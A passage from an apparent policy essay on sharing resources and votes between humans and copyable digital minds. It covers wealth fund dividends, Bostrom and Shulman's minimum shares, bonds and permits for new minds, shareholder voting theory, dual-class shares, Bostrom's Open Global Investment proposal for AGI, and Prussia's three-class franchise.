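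Sanders introduced the bill as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. In August, the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) listed one sponsor and no further action. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then. Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that it would drive AI companies abroad. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are a poor basis for a sovereign wealth fund because they differ so much from the industries that usually finance such funds.

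President Trump also supports a public stake, but the administration has not settled on its form. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the equity into Trump Accounts. These are investment accounts for American children, and the Treasury contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028.

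### Counting recipients once or repeatedly

The venture investor Scott Stanford complains in The Information that all these proposals leave the equity with the government and make it unclear how a citizen would get a stake. His criticism is too broad if the shares go into personal accounts. But whether the shares are held in a common fund or personally largely determines how copying affects everyone else.

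Suppose the community of 99 humans and one digital mind gets the 100,000 it shares each month from assets worth 24 million, which return 5 per cent a year. The community could keep the assets in one fund, or give each member an account worth 240,000. The table shows what happens once the digital mind has made 150 copies of itself.

| Form of the grant | When the state counts people | Monthly income of each human | Monthly income of the lineage |
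|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund with equal dividends | At every payment | 400 | 60,400 |
| Accounts for the first 100 people only | Once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accounts for the first 100 and for every new mind | Whenever someone makes a mind | 1,000, less tax | 151,000 |

Only the second scheme withstands copying, because after the first day income depends on assets rather than on the number of people. Altman's slices would work this way if each person received a fixed percentage of the compute once and for all, but would work like the common fund if the supplier redivided the compute every month.

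Direct payments from Sanders's fund would belong in the first row. Alaska already counts the recipients of its oil fund's dividend every year, and the bill lists dividends of $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. One new resident barely reduces anyone's dividend because several hundred thousand people share the payout, but a lineage could add that many recipients in a day if the state accepted them as residents.

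Trump Accounts belong in the third row as long as the Treasury keeps paying for new births. The state can afford that for human children, but in the example it would need another 36 million for the copies, 1.5 times all the assets at the start. If it raised the money from the 99 humans, each would owe about 364,000, more than their entire account.

The second scheme also disadvantages ordinary children. A child born the day after the grant receives nothing from the state and depends on gifts or an inheritance. If two account holders leave everything to their children, an only child inherits 480,000, while each of four siblings inherits 120,000. Holdings would become even more unequal if people could sell their grants.

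### Minimum shares for existing humanity

In their *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman consider how to divide everything that people might one day reach, including other galaxies. They suggest three minimum levels and regard the case for each as plausible, but weaker than the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant, broadly distributed fraction of the total, such as 10 per cent.

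If the accessible universe has 10²¹ stars, a round number used for illustration, a quadrillionth of it is still a million stars. The next table compares that share with the 10 per cent share and with 0.01 per cent, a figure from an earlier paper by the same authors. It assumes each share is divided equally among 8.3 billion people.

| Allocation to existing humans | Part of all resources | Quadrillionths per person |
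|---|---|---|
| One quadrillionth each | 0.00083% | 1 |
| 0.01% in total | 0.01% | 12 |
| 10% in total | 10% | 12,000 |

Giving everybody a quadrillionth of the universe is safe only if "everybody" refers to a fixed list. A quadrillion minds with that share would use up the universe, and 8.3 billion people would reach that number if each made about 120,000 copies of themselves. The 10 per cent share does not have this problem because it belongs to a group whose membership is already fixed.

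The figure of 0.01 per cent comes from Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of three policies. One gives all resources to humans. Another gives everything to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from each unit of resources. The third is a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would consider the compromise about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because even a ten-thousandth of the total would be vast wealth.

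Each side should therefore prefer the compromise to a gamble. If a coin toss decided who got everything, each would have an equal chance of its best outcome and of one it considered nearly worthless. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend the compromise because it hedges against moral error, respects different moral views, and is politically practical.

Their 90 per cent figure depends on how quickly humans lose interest in further wealth. Suppose each tenfold increase is worth as much to humans as the last. The energy of 10²¹ stars like the Sun is about 10³⁴ times what humanity now uses, or 34 tenfold steps. A ten-thousandth of that energy is 30 steps above current use, so the compromise would be about 88 per cent as good as having everything. For people who want as many galaxies as possible, it would be only 0.01 per cent as good.

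The compromise would also be terrible for humans in a poor economy. If the community of 100 adopted it now, its 99 humans would share 10 a month, and the fund would have to grow 9,900-fold before each of them had 1,000 again. A treaty could guarantee humans a fixed income until their 0.01 per cent share was worth more.

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping the agreement once humans are a tiny and comparatively slow minority. One approach is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. They point out that societies already protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they doubt whether it is fair to design minds to consent. Many people would object if parents engineered their children's genes to make them respect existing property rights.

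### Who owes a newcomer a share

A fixed division of resources favours whoever was present when it was made. Philosophers who think people should have equal resources have long disagreed about who must provide for a child born afterwards.

Eric Rakowski argues in *Equal Justice* (1991) that parents must provide their child's share out of their own. Children exist because particular people create them, and Rakowski denies that two people may, by choosing to have a child, oblige everyone else to live on less. On this view, the 99 humans in the example keep 1,000 a month each, and the digital mind must support its copies out of its own 1,000. If a fair share is 1,000, it cannot provide for even one copy and should save up before making any. If it makes 150 anyway, it and its copies have 6.62 a month each.

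The obvious objection is that the copies are then worse off because of their maker's choice. Egalitarians like Rakowski believe that nobody should be worse off through bad luck they could not have avoided, and having a reckless maker seems a clear case of such luck. The objection is less clear for exact copies, since each of them remembers deciding to copy itself and perhaps still approves. If that makes the copies responsible, they have no complaint against the 99, but they would still have as good a claim to the lineage's 1,000 as the original, who remembers the same decision. A mind designed from scratch, or copied by a thief, made no such decision, so the objection fully applies to it.

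Refusing all help would also be harsh. If a digital mind needs 10 a month to keep running, 6.62 is too little. The other 99 could cover the shortfall for about 5 a month each, which seems a small price for 151 lives. But if makers can count on this help, they have less reason to stop making copies. With 9,999 copies, the lineage's basic needs would take the entire fund.

In *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995), Paula Casal and Andrew Williams argue that justice may require a tax on parents whose children make other people worse off, but need not require a subsidy for parents whose children make others better off. When the community divides its fund by headcount, the 150 copies cost the 99 humans 59,400 a month, so a tax of 396 per copy would restore the humans' incomes. The original cannot pay the total from its own 400. If the copies pay, they keep 4 a month each, and the burden again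 falls on minds that may have had no say. This average rate would also be too low for someone who makes only a few copies, because the first copy costs the humans 980 a month in total and the 150th only 159.

Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne start from property instead of parenthood. They are left-libertarians, who hold that people own themselves and what they make, but that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (2009) applies such views to later generations. Nobody made the land or the minerals, so on an equal-share version of the theory a newcomer has as good a claim to them as anyone already here. That claim doesn't extend to a data centre that others built, though its owners may owe something for the site and the metals in its chips.

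Suppose that 30,000 of the community's 100,000 is rent from land and minerals, and that the first 100 people earned the other 70,000 by building machines together. After the copying, 250 people share the rent at 120 each, and the first 100 keep 700 each from the machines. A human's income falls from 1,000 to 820. The lineage's income rises from 1,000 to 18,820, so copying still pays if a copy costs less than about 119 a month to run. When only natural wealth is shared equally, copying dilutes only that part of other people's income. Each copy also gets an income that does not depend on its maker's generosity.

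In *Children as Public Goods?* (2013), Serena Olsaretti challenges the assumption that having children is a private project. She argues that societies deliberately share the benefits of children through common institutions. When children grow up, their taxes support pensions and public services for everyone, including people who never had children. In her view, it is unfair to share in these benefits while leaving parents to bear all the costs.

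Whether this applies to the 150 copies depends on what they contribute. If each paid 500 a month into the fund, it would grow to 175,000 and pay everyone 700, so the humans would still lose 300 each. At 1,000 per copy, the humans would break even. At 1,200, they would receive 1,120 each, and Olsaretti's argument would give the humans reason to help pay for making the copies.

If competition among copies pushed wages down to subsistence, the copies would have almost nothing to tax, and most of the gain from their work would go to the owners of hardware and natural resources. By Olsaretti's reasoning, the community could ask those owners to contribute, or tax them so that everyone shared the gain, before it asked the 99 humans to support the copies.

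### Bonds and permits

A state can avoid some of these disputes by settling who pays before a new mind exists. It could require makers to post a bond for each new mind, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, or to obtain one of a limited number of permits.

At a 5 per cent annual return, a bond of 2,400 would pay 10 a month indefinitely, enough to keep a digital mind running. A bond of 240,000 would pay 1,000 a month, an equal share in the original community. The digital mind could use its account of 240,000 to endow itself and 99 copies at the lower level. At the higher level, it could make only one copy, and would have to give that copy everything it had. Legislators would therefore have to decide whether a maker owes a new mind just enough to survive or an equal share. They would also have to decide whether the bond should be in money or hardware, because an old mind may be unable to use more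 efficient algorithms.

A bond answers much of the objection about the maker's choice, since every mind starts with something to live on. It would be especially useful when the maker is a company. Bostrom and Shulman note that firms and states may lack the sympathy that normally leads parents to look after their children.

The same rule would be much harder on human parents. If a child needs 500 a month for 18 years, the bond would be about 70,000, and many poor couples could never have children. Human parents provide food and care as the child grows, and few have children faster than they can support them. A law could exempt anyone, human or digital, who makes new minds no faster than human families do.

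Permits limit the number of new minds directly. If the community allowed five new minds a year, the payment per head would fall from 1,000 to 952 in the first year instead of to 400. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable licences for human births, with an equal allowance for every woman. An equal allowance would not limit copying if copies also received one. With one permit for each mind, new or old, a population of 100 could grow to 200, then 400, then 800. To limit copying, the state would have to fix the total number of permits or give them to lineages rather than to individual minds, and a permit would not provide the new mind with an income.

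Neither rule works well against a maker who ignores it. The state can fine the maker and seize the hardware, but it cannot delete the unlicensed minds without punishing them for someone else's offence. If the maker has no money left, the rest of the community must decide whether to support those minds.

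## One share, one vote in companies

Companies have long allocated votes by shares. Most give every ordinary share one vote and an equal part of any dividend, so an investor with 100 of 1,000 shares has a tenth of the votes. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and supervise the managers. They also vote on mergers and on changes to the company's charter. Most shareholders vote by proxy, authorising someone else, usually the company's managers, to vote for them.

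### From one vote per member to one vote per share

English common law gave each member of a corporation one vote unless its charter provided otherwise. Lawyers had developed this rule for towns and other bodies that had no shares. Business companies modified it, and many in early nineteenth-century America limited the votes of large shareholders. The first Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, used a sliding scale.

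| Shares held | Votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 10 |
| 60 | 15 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 200 or more | 30 |

Alexander Hamilton, who designed the First Bank of the United States, thought that one vote per share would let a few large holders control it, but that one vote per person would give them too little weight. He proposed a scale on which votes rose more slowly than shares. Any such scale rewards holders who split their shares among several names. Under Hamilton's, 200 shares carried 30 votes if held under one name and 200 votes if held under 200 names.

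By 1900 one vote per share had become the normal rule in American companies, and historians disagree about why. Colleen Dunlavy, who in 2004 drew attention to the change, attributes it to how people thought of companies. Companies that capped each shareholder's votes treated shareholders somewhat like citizens, whose voice should not depend mainly on their wealth, while those that gave one vote per share treated them as investors. Dunlavy calls the result of one vote per share plutocracy.

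In 2014, Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler proposed that early companies capped large shareholders' votes to protect shareholders who were also customers. Many of these companies ran turnpikes, bridges, canals or banks with little local competition, and their shareholders were often merchants and landowners who needed these services. Suppose a turnpike company could earn an extra 1,000 a year by raising its tolls. A merchant who owns 1 per cent of the shares but pays 5 per cent of the tolls would gain 10 in dividends and pay 50 more in tolls. An investor who owns 40 per cent and never uses the road would gain 400. A cap on the investor's votes would protect the merchant. Companies could drop the caps once customers had other protection, such as price regulation, competition law or public ownership.

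According to *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (Southern California Law Review, 2024), large investors wanted one vote per share because managers were using small shareholders' proxies to stay in office, a cause that earlier historians had overlooked. Suppose six investors own 100 shares each and 400 people own one share each. With one vote per shareholder, managers who collect 204 proxies from small holders control the company, although those holders own only about a fifth of the shares. With one vote per share, the six investors have 600 of the 1,000 votes and can dismiss the managers.

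Under one share, one vote, small shareholders needed protection from large ones. From the 1870s many states required *cumulative voting*, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on one candidate. If a company elects five directors, each share carries five votes. A group with 300 of 1,000 shares can give all its 1,500 votes to one person. The other shareholders have 3,500 votes, too few to give five candidates more than 1,500 each, so the group wins a seat. Under ordinary voting the majority would have filled all five seats. Because votes still depend on the number of shares, shareholders gain no votes by splitting their holdings among several people.

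These explanations are compatible, but Hansmann and Pargendler's has the clearest implication for votes weighted by compute. A digital mind that rents its hardware depends on the owner's prices even more than a merchant depended on a turnpike's tolls. If votes were weighted by ownership of compute, the owners could outvote the minds that pay them rent.

### Why votes should follow the residual claim

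The standard economic defence of shareholder voting comes from the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, writing in 1983. They argue that votes should go to those with the *residual claim*, the right to whatever is left after a company has paid its fixed obligations. Suppose a company owes lenders, staff and suppliers a total of 80 a year. If its earnings rise from 100 to 110, the amount left for shareholders rises from 20 to 30, while the others still receive 80. The shareholders therefore have the strongest reason to choose directors who will raise the company's earnings. Giving each share one vote also makes each shareholder's influence proportional to what they stand to gain or lose.

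Grossman and Hart (1987), in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, consider this argument incomplete. When thousands of people each own a few shares, none of them has enough at stake to watch the managers closely. A company could also motivate managers by tying their pay to profit, without changing who votes. Grossman and Hart look instead at takeovers, in which one buyer acquires enough votes to replace the managers.

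They separate two benefits of control. The first is the company's market value, shared by everyone who holds its securities. The second is private benefits, which go only to whoever is in charge. These include perks, advantages for the controller's other businesses and, in extreme cases, money diverted from the company.

In their example, a company is worth 100 under its present managers, who get no private benefit. Under a buyer it would be worth only 3, but the buyer would get a private benefit worth 1. If every share has one vote, the buyer needs half the shares. These would be worth 1.5 under the buyer, so with the private benefit the buyer can pay at most 2.5 for them. The shareholders have no reason to accept, because the same shares are worth 50 if the bid fails.

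Now suppose the company has two classes of shares. One class has all the votes and 1 per cent of the income, and the other has the remaining 99 per cent of the income. The voting class is worth 1 under the present managers. If the buyer offers 1.01 for it, its holders gain by selling. The buyer then has shares worth 0.03 and a private benefit of 1, for a profit of 0.02.

| | One share, one vote | All votes in a class with 1% of the income |
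|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares the buyer seeks, under the present managers | 50 | 1 |
| Most the buyer can pay | 2.5 | 1.03 |
| Does the bid succeed? | No | Yes |
| What shareholders have afterwards, including sale proceeds | 100 | 3.98 |

The buyer destroys 96 units of value to make a profit of 0.02. One share, one vote prevents this by making the buyer pay for a large part of the income along with the votes.

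One share, one vote does not protect a company from a worse buyer if the buyer's private benefit from control is large. Suppose a company is worth 100 under its present managers and would be worth 80 under a buyer, who would also get a private benefit of 30. The buyer can pay up to 70 for half the shares, which are worth only 50 under the present managers. Grossman and Hart prove that one share, one vote with simple majority rule is best when the buyer's private benefit is likely to be small compared with that of the present managers. They think private benefits are usually small, partly because managers owe legal duties to shareholders.

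If both sides want control for private reasons, separating votes from income can even help shareholders. The rivals bid against each other for the votes, and shareholders collect some of what control is worth to the winner. But the winner may be a worse manager. Harris and Raviv (1988) find a similar conflict in *Corporate Governance*. They show that one share, one vote and simple majority rule are best for society under certain conditions, but that a founder free to choose would sell votes and income as separate securities.

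Later theory gives another reason to separate votes from claims to income. Managers often know more about a company than outsiders do, and may use that knowledge to demand too high a price for a controlling block of shares. Adams and Ferreira (2026) explain in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that if a small block carries most of the votes, fewer claims to income have to change hands, so the two sides have less to disagree about. A better manager may then find it easier to take over.

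Protecting small investors does not necessarily require a law mandating equal votes. Burkart and Lee (2007) point out in *The One Share - One Vote Debate* that rational investors expect a controlling insider to take advantage of them, so they pay less for their shares. This argument does not apply to politics, because people born with little voting power receive no discount in return.

### What happens when insiders have extra votes

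In June 2026 the rocket company SpaceX listed its shares at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The public bought shares with one vote each, while Elon Musk and a small group of insiders kept shares with ten. According to Adams and Ferreira, Musk has a claim to about 42 per cent of the company's income but holds more than 80 per cent of the votes. He could have kept a majority with a much smaller stake, because insiders with ten votes per share need only a little over 9 per cent of all shares to outvote the public.

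Companies with such *dual-class* shares used to be uncommon in the United States. Adams and Ferreira find that they rose from about 10 per cent of new listings in 2000 to about 35 per cent in 2025, mostly because of founder-led technology companies. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019, revised 2026) puts the 2025 figure above 40 per cent.

With dual-class shares, as with ordinary ones, shareholders can't gain votes by splitting their holdings among several owners. But at SpaceX, dual-class shares give one person four fifths of the votes with only two fifths of the equity.

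Researchers have found it hard to establish whether insiders' extra votes harm companies. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) compared American dual-class companies with one another and found that they were worth more when insiders had a larger claim to the income, and less when insiders had more of the votes. An earlier version of the study, *Incentives vs. Control*, found that companies also invested less when insiders had more votes, as one would expect if secure managers became complacent. But founders choose a share structure with their company's prospects in mind, so the structure may not have caused these differences.

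Kim and colleagues address this problem by following companies that switched. Of about 1,150 American companies that had dual-class shares at some time between 1971 and 2022, about 230 adopted them after starting with a single class, and about 350 gave them up. They measure value by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. In the year a company adopted dual-class shares, its q rose by 0.21 relative to similar companies that kept a single class. Ten years later this advantage had essentially disappeared, although the companies still produced more patents.

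Kim and colleagues think founders work harder on long projects when shareholders cannot dismiss them once the work is done, but exploit that security more as the company ages. Share prices fit this account. When companies no more than 12 years old announced a switch to dual-class shares, their shares rose by an average of 2.9 per cent relative to the market. The average change for older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, which implies a small fall.

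One remedy is a *sunset clause*, which ends the extra votes after a set time or when the founder sells. But Kim and colleagues warn that a founder who expects to lose control may put in less effort from the start. That problem seems less important for political votes, which usually aren't meant to reward a founder's work. The ten-year pattern supports putting an expiry date on fixed voting weights, as MacAskill and Hadshar recommend for countries in an AGI project.

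Other recent evidence is mixed. *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2025) found that the stock market as a whole rose after regulatory events that made dual-class shares less likely and fell after those that made them more likely. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues, because the companies that choose to switch may be those that benefit most. *Control risk premium* (Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues, 2025) found that outside shareholders in dual-class companies earn higher returns, apparently as compensation for the risk of having little control. Adams and Ferreira find no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer, and still consider the research on company value inconclusive.

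### Votes without a stake

The argument from the residual claim assumes that people who vote shares also gain or lose with them. In *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, Hu and Hamermesh (2024) call this the foundational premise of corporate governance. Financial markets make it easy to separate the votes from the gains and losses. Suppose a fund buys 1,000 shares and signs a contract under which a bank covers any fall in the price and receives any rise. The fund has 1,000 votes but no financial interest in how well the company does.

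Hu and Black named this practice *empty voting* in *Empty Voting and Hidden Morphable Ownership*. They found that hedge funds had been especially aggressive in separating votes from ownership, and that existing law barely regulated it. In a well-known 2004 case, the hedge fund Perry owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which the drug company Mylan planned to buy at a high price. Perry acquired almost 10 per cent of Mylan and hedged against a fall in Mylan's share price. It could then vote as a Mylan shareholder for the deal, and it would profit even if Mylan overpaid.

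Votes weighted by compute could also be held by parties with little stake in the outcome. For example, the owner of a data centre might sell all its output for the next ten years at a fixed price. The owner would keep the votes, while the customers would bear the consequences of any policy that affected how useful the machines were. To find out who had a stake, officials would have to inspect a party's contracts as well as its hardware.

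### Law and listing rules

Company law mostly leaves voting weights to founders. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. From 1926, the New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies with non-voting shares, but it abandoned its one share, one vote requirement in 1986 because rival exchanges had no such rule. American exchanges now accept companies that have unequal votes when they list, but restrict listed companies from reducing the votes of existing shareholders.

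Other financial centres have relaxed their rules to attract listings. Hong Kong began admitting some dual-class companies in 2018, with a limit of ten votes per share. Britain loosened its restrictions in July 2024 and now lets founders keep extra votes indefinitely, while institutions that invested before the listing lose theirs after ten years. A 2024 European Union directive requires member states, by 5 December 2026, to let companies adopt multiple-vote shares when they first list on certain markets used mainly by smaller firms. They must also protect other shareholders, for example by capping the number of votes per share.

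In March 2025, Delaware weakened some legal protection against controlling shareholders by making it harder to challenge deals in which they have a personal interest. For most such deals, approval by independent directors or by a majority of the other shareholders is now enough. Adams and Ferreira cite a warning by Bebchuk and Kastiel that controlling shareholders will exploit outside investors more as legal constraints loosen.

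### Shareholder voting as a model for political voice

One share, one vote works tolerably well in companies because of several conditions that a political community may not meet. One is that shareholders have roughly the same aim. They disagree about strategy, but nearly all want their shares to be worth more, and a dividend benefits each holder in proportion to their stake. Citizens disagree about both what the state is for and how to run it. The early turnpike companies had a similar problem because some owners wanted profits and others wanted cheap roads, and many of them did not use proportional votes.

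The law reinforces the common aim by requiring equal treatment of equal shares. A shareholder with 51 per cent of the shares and votes normally receives 51 per cent of any distribution and cannot vote to take the rest. By contrast, a party with 51 per cent of the votes in a legislature can tax everyone else and spend the proceeds on itself, within constitutional limits. The private benefits of control are therefore much larger in a state than in most companies, and Grossman and Hart's case for proportional votes depends on those benefits being small.

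Shareholders can also leave much more easily than citizens can. Someone who dislikes the directors of a listed company can usually sell their shares within minutes, although the price may already reflect the directors' mistakes. Leaving a country means giving up a home, a job and often a language, and another country has to agree to take the person in. A digital mind could move over a network much faster than a human could emigrate, but only if its current host released it and someone elsewhere supplied the hardware.

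Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. This makes it reasonable for people with small stakes to accept little influence, but it also distorts the decisions of those who vote. Suppose a company owes 80 and can either earn a safe 100 or take a gamble that yields 150 or 40 with equal probability. The gamble earns less on average, 95, but after the debt is paid it leaves shareholders an average of 35, compared with 20 from the safe option.

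| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average from the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total earned | 100 | 150 | 40 | 95 |
| Lenders, staff and suppliers | 80 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Shareholders | 20 | 70 | 0 | 35 |

Shareholders gain from the gamble because others bear most of the loss if it fails. Lenders can protect themselves with higher interest rates or contracts that forbid such risks. Citizens with few votes have no comparable bargaining power, and may lose their freedom or their lives. A digital mind that lost its hardware might stop running.

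The last condition is that people without shares have protection from outside the company. Staff, customers and neighbours can sue it, and they vote for the legislature that regulates it. If votes for the legislature were also allocated by shares, people without shares would have no other body to turn to. Shareholder voting is therefore a better precedent for governing a jointly owned data centre than for making the laws it operates under.

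### Open Global Investment

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes using shareholding to govern the development of AGI while leaving law-making to states. One or more companies, open to investors worldwide, would develop AGI under rules set by a host government. Bostrom presents this model as an option to compare with others, without great confidence that it is best. Existing AI companies already roughly resemble it, and some are moving closer. Marco Mari noted on Columbia Law School's blog in October 2026 that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares.

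In the most detailed version, a single listed company, "AGI Corp", leads AGI development from the United States. Private investors, governments, pension funds and charities buy its shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government can forbid unsafe products or stop work on more advanced models, but promises not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. The company could make expropriation harder by placing data centres in several countries. Bostrom also mentions a technical lock that would let a set number of parties, acting together, disable critical hardware.

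Bostrom's main reason for using a company is that the laws and habits protecting property are old and have survived many political changes, whereas a new international body would be untested. Wide shareholding would also give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in upholding the arrangement, and might make rival states less inclined to race or attack. Since the model requires few changes, governments could adopt it even if AGI arrived soon.

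Bostrom also argues that the model would distribute influence more equally than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide stock ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and the other 95.8 per cent of the world's people had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96.

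The ranking reverses if the measure is how much the richest 1 per cent of people could own. They hold almost half of the world's wealth, and would own about as much of AGI Corp if investment followed wealth. In a project that all Americans owned equally, no group of that size could own more than 24 per cent. So although Bostrom's model is better at including people outside the United States, the national project would do more to limit the power of the very rich, provided that American democracy controls it. Bostrom doubts that one can count on such democratic control.

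People's influence over a company may also differ from their share of its stock if some shares carry extra votes. Bostrom gives a hypothetical example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 0.1 per cent of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 0.1 per cent would have a majority. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely distributed. But a founder can use unequal votes to keep control of a company with a million shareholders, so a proposal that relies on wide ownership needs to limit them.

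Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but replies that they would plausibly have even less under most realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf. A charity that did so could give each beneficiary one vote in deciding how to cast its shareholder votes.

Critics also object that the model would reward founders and early investors who, in their view, endangered everyone by racing to build AGI. The host government could take back part of their gains through ordinary progressive taxes, but rates close to 100 per cent would amount to the expropriation that the model rules out. Taxes would reduce the founders' votes only if the founders had to sell shares to pay them.

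In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar make the more basic objection that corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has never been tested at doing so. A company that built AGI would have to decide whose instructions its systems follow. If they followed the chief executive's, autocracy would probably result. If they followed those of the company's governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or stop obeying the governing bodies. Even if none of this happened, power would still belong to the small part of society that owned shares.

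They concede that a private company is less likely than a state to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and has far more force. They expect that if a company became too powerful, its government would take it over, but hastily and without involving other countries. They therefore prefer a project that several governments lead from the start.

The disagreement is largely about what the record of corporate law proves. Shareholders' rights have survived because courts can order a company to hold a vote, open its books or remove a director, and the police can enforce the order. Bostrom's model preserves this arrangement as long as the host state remains stronger than the company, which is more likely if several companies develop AGI at a similar pace. If one company got far ahead, a court order might no longer be enough to protect shareholders' rights. Their votes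 would then have an effect only if the company's AI systems acted on them, or if outsiders could still shut down its hardware.

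## Property-weighted and plural franchises and why they ended

In the nineteenth century, several European states also weighted votes by wealth in public elections. Prussia sorted voters into classes by the tax they paid, Swedish municipalities gave votes in proportion to income, and Belgium and Britain gave some men extra votes. All four systems had ended by 1950. Only Sweden's was strictly share-weighted. Under the others, people could have gained votes by copying themselves, if they had been able to.

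| System | What gave a voter more weight | Largest weight | Could dividing a holding among several voters add votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1849–1918 | Direct taxes, in three classes | All of a ward's first class | Sometimes |
| Swedish local government, 1862–1909 | Taxable income | No limit | No, apart from rounding |
| Belgium, 1893–1919 | Family home, property or education | Three votes | Yes |
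| Britain, until 1948 | Business premises or a university degree | Two votes from 1918 | Yes |

### Thirds of the tax in Prussia

Prussia used a three-class franchise to elect the lower house of parliament and most town councils. *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise* (Becker and Hornung, 2020) describes how the parliamentary elections worked.

1. Officials listed a municipality's voters, all of them men, in order of the direct tax they paid.
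2. Starting from the top, they put men into the first class until it accounted for a third of all the tax.
3. The next men on the list, who paid the second third, formed the second class. Everyone else was in the third.
4. Voters met in local wards, where each class chose the same number of delegates by a show of hands.
5. The delegates from all the wards in a constituency met to elect between one and three members of parliament.

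On average, a vote in the first class counted about 17.5 times as much as a vote in the third. The gap was much larger in one ward in the county of Belgard.

| Class | Voters | Tax paid, in thalers | Weight of each voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 364 and 237 | 80 |
| Second | 2 | 213 and 189 | 80 |
| Third | 160 | 102 by one man, 396 by the other 159 together | 1 |

The man who paid 102 thalers paid more than half as much as the man who paid 189, but his vote had an eightieth of the weight. Votes could differ in weight even among men who paid the same tax. In a ward in the county of Schleiden, three men paid 270 thalers each. Two of them made up the first class. The third was in the second class with ten others, who together paid 260 thalers, so his vote had less than a fifth of the weight of a first-class vote.

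One rich man could be the only voter in a class, as the steelmaker Alfred Krupp was in his ward in Essen. William Dawson's *Municipal Life & Government in Germany* (1914) reports that four people made up the first class in Essen's council elections while the last Herr Krupp was alive. When he died, the class grew to 600. The other three members' shares of the class's vote each fell from a quarter to one six-hundredth, even if they paid as much tax as before. In Berlin in 1912, 936 men in the first class elected as many councillors as 353,704 men in the third.

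Companies could vote in some council elections. In one small industrial commune in 1913, a factory director voted alone in the first class on the firm's behalf and elected a councillor, then voted alone in the second class on his own account and elected himself. Had he and the firm been a single taxpayer, they would have voted in only one class. The classes were based on equal amounts of tax, but the rule was not split-proof, because dividing one taxpayer into two could win more seats. For example, an owner who paid 600 of a commune's 900 in tax would fill the first class and elect a third of the council. If the same owner counted as two taxpayers paying 300 each, the owner would fill the first two classes and elect two thirds.

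### Who gained from Prussia's unequal votes

In 1913 the Social Democrats had about 28 per cent of the votes in the first stage of the election and won 10 of the 443 seats, while the German Conservative Party had about 15 per cent and won 149. The three classes were only partly responsible for this gap. Constituency boundaries had hardly changed since the 1860s and favoured the countryside, and voters had to declare their choice in front of their employers. *Cost of living in German towns* estimated that nearly 70 per cent of Essen's inhabitants depended on the Krupp works.

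Historians have usually held that the system served the Junkers, the landowning nobility of eastern Prussia. Becker and Hornung tested this with the 329 votes between 1867 and 1903 in which the lower house recorded how each member voted. They placed 1,903 members on a scale from liberal to conservative based on how often they voted together. They then compared each member's position with how unequal the three classes were in his constituency, allowing for differences in land ownership, industry, religion, literacy and other conditions.

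Members from constituencies with more unequal votes were more liberal. Those from constituencies at the 90th percentile of inequality between classes were about 0.2 more liberal, on a scale from −1 to 1, than those from constituencies at the 10th. Members from constituencies with more unequal land ownership were less liberal, as the older view would predict. To explain the link between unequal votes and liberalism, Becker and Hornung argue that industrial fortunes raised the tax needed to enter the first class, so factory owners pushed landowners out of it. The link was stronger where large firms were common, and it did not appear in members' votes about the church.

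Prussian liberals were not necessarily egalitarian. They defended free primary schooling but also wanted larger tax deductions for income from shares. In 1899 they supported a canal between the Rhine and the Elbe, which landowners feared would bring in cheap grain. The house rejected the canal by 212 votes to 209. Becker and Hornung's estimates imply that a moderate increase in vote inequality would have reversed that result.

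The study compares constituencies that all used the same franchise, so it does not show how an equal franchise would have changed Prussian policy. Its main measure of class sizes also dates from 1893, after many of the votes had taken place. But it undermines the assumption that weighting votes by wealth always helps an old elite. Prussia's rulers had tied votes to tax when landowners paid much of it, and the benefit moved to industrialists as they became richer. Votes tied to compute could likewise shift to whichever firms build the most of it.

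### Votes in proportion to income in Sweden

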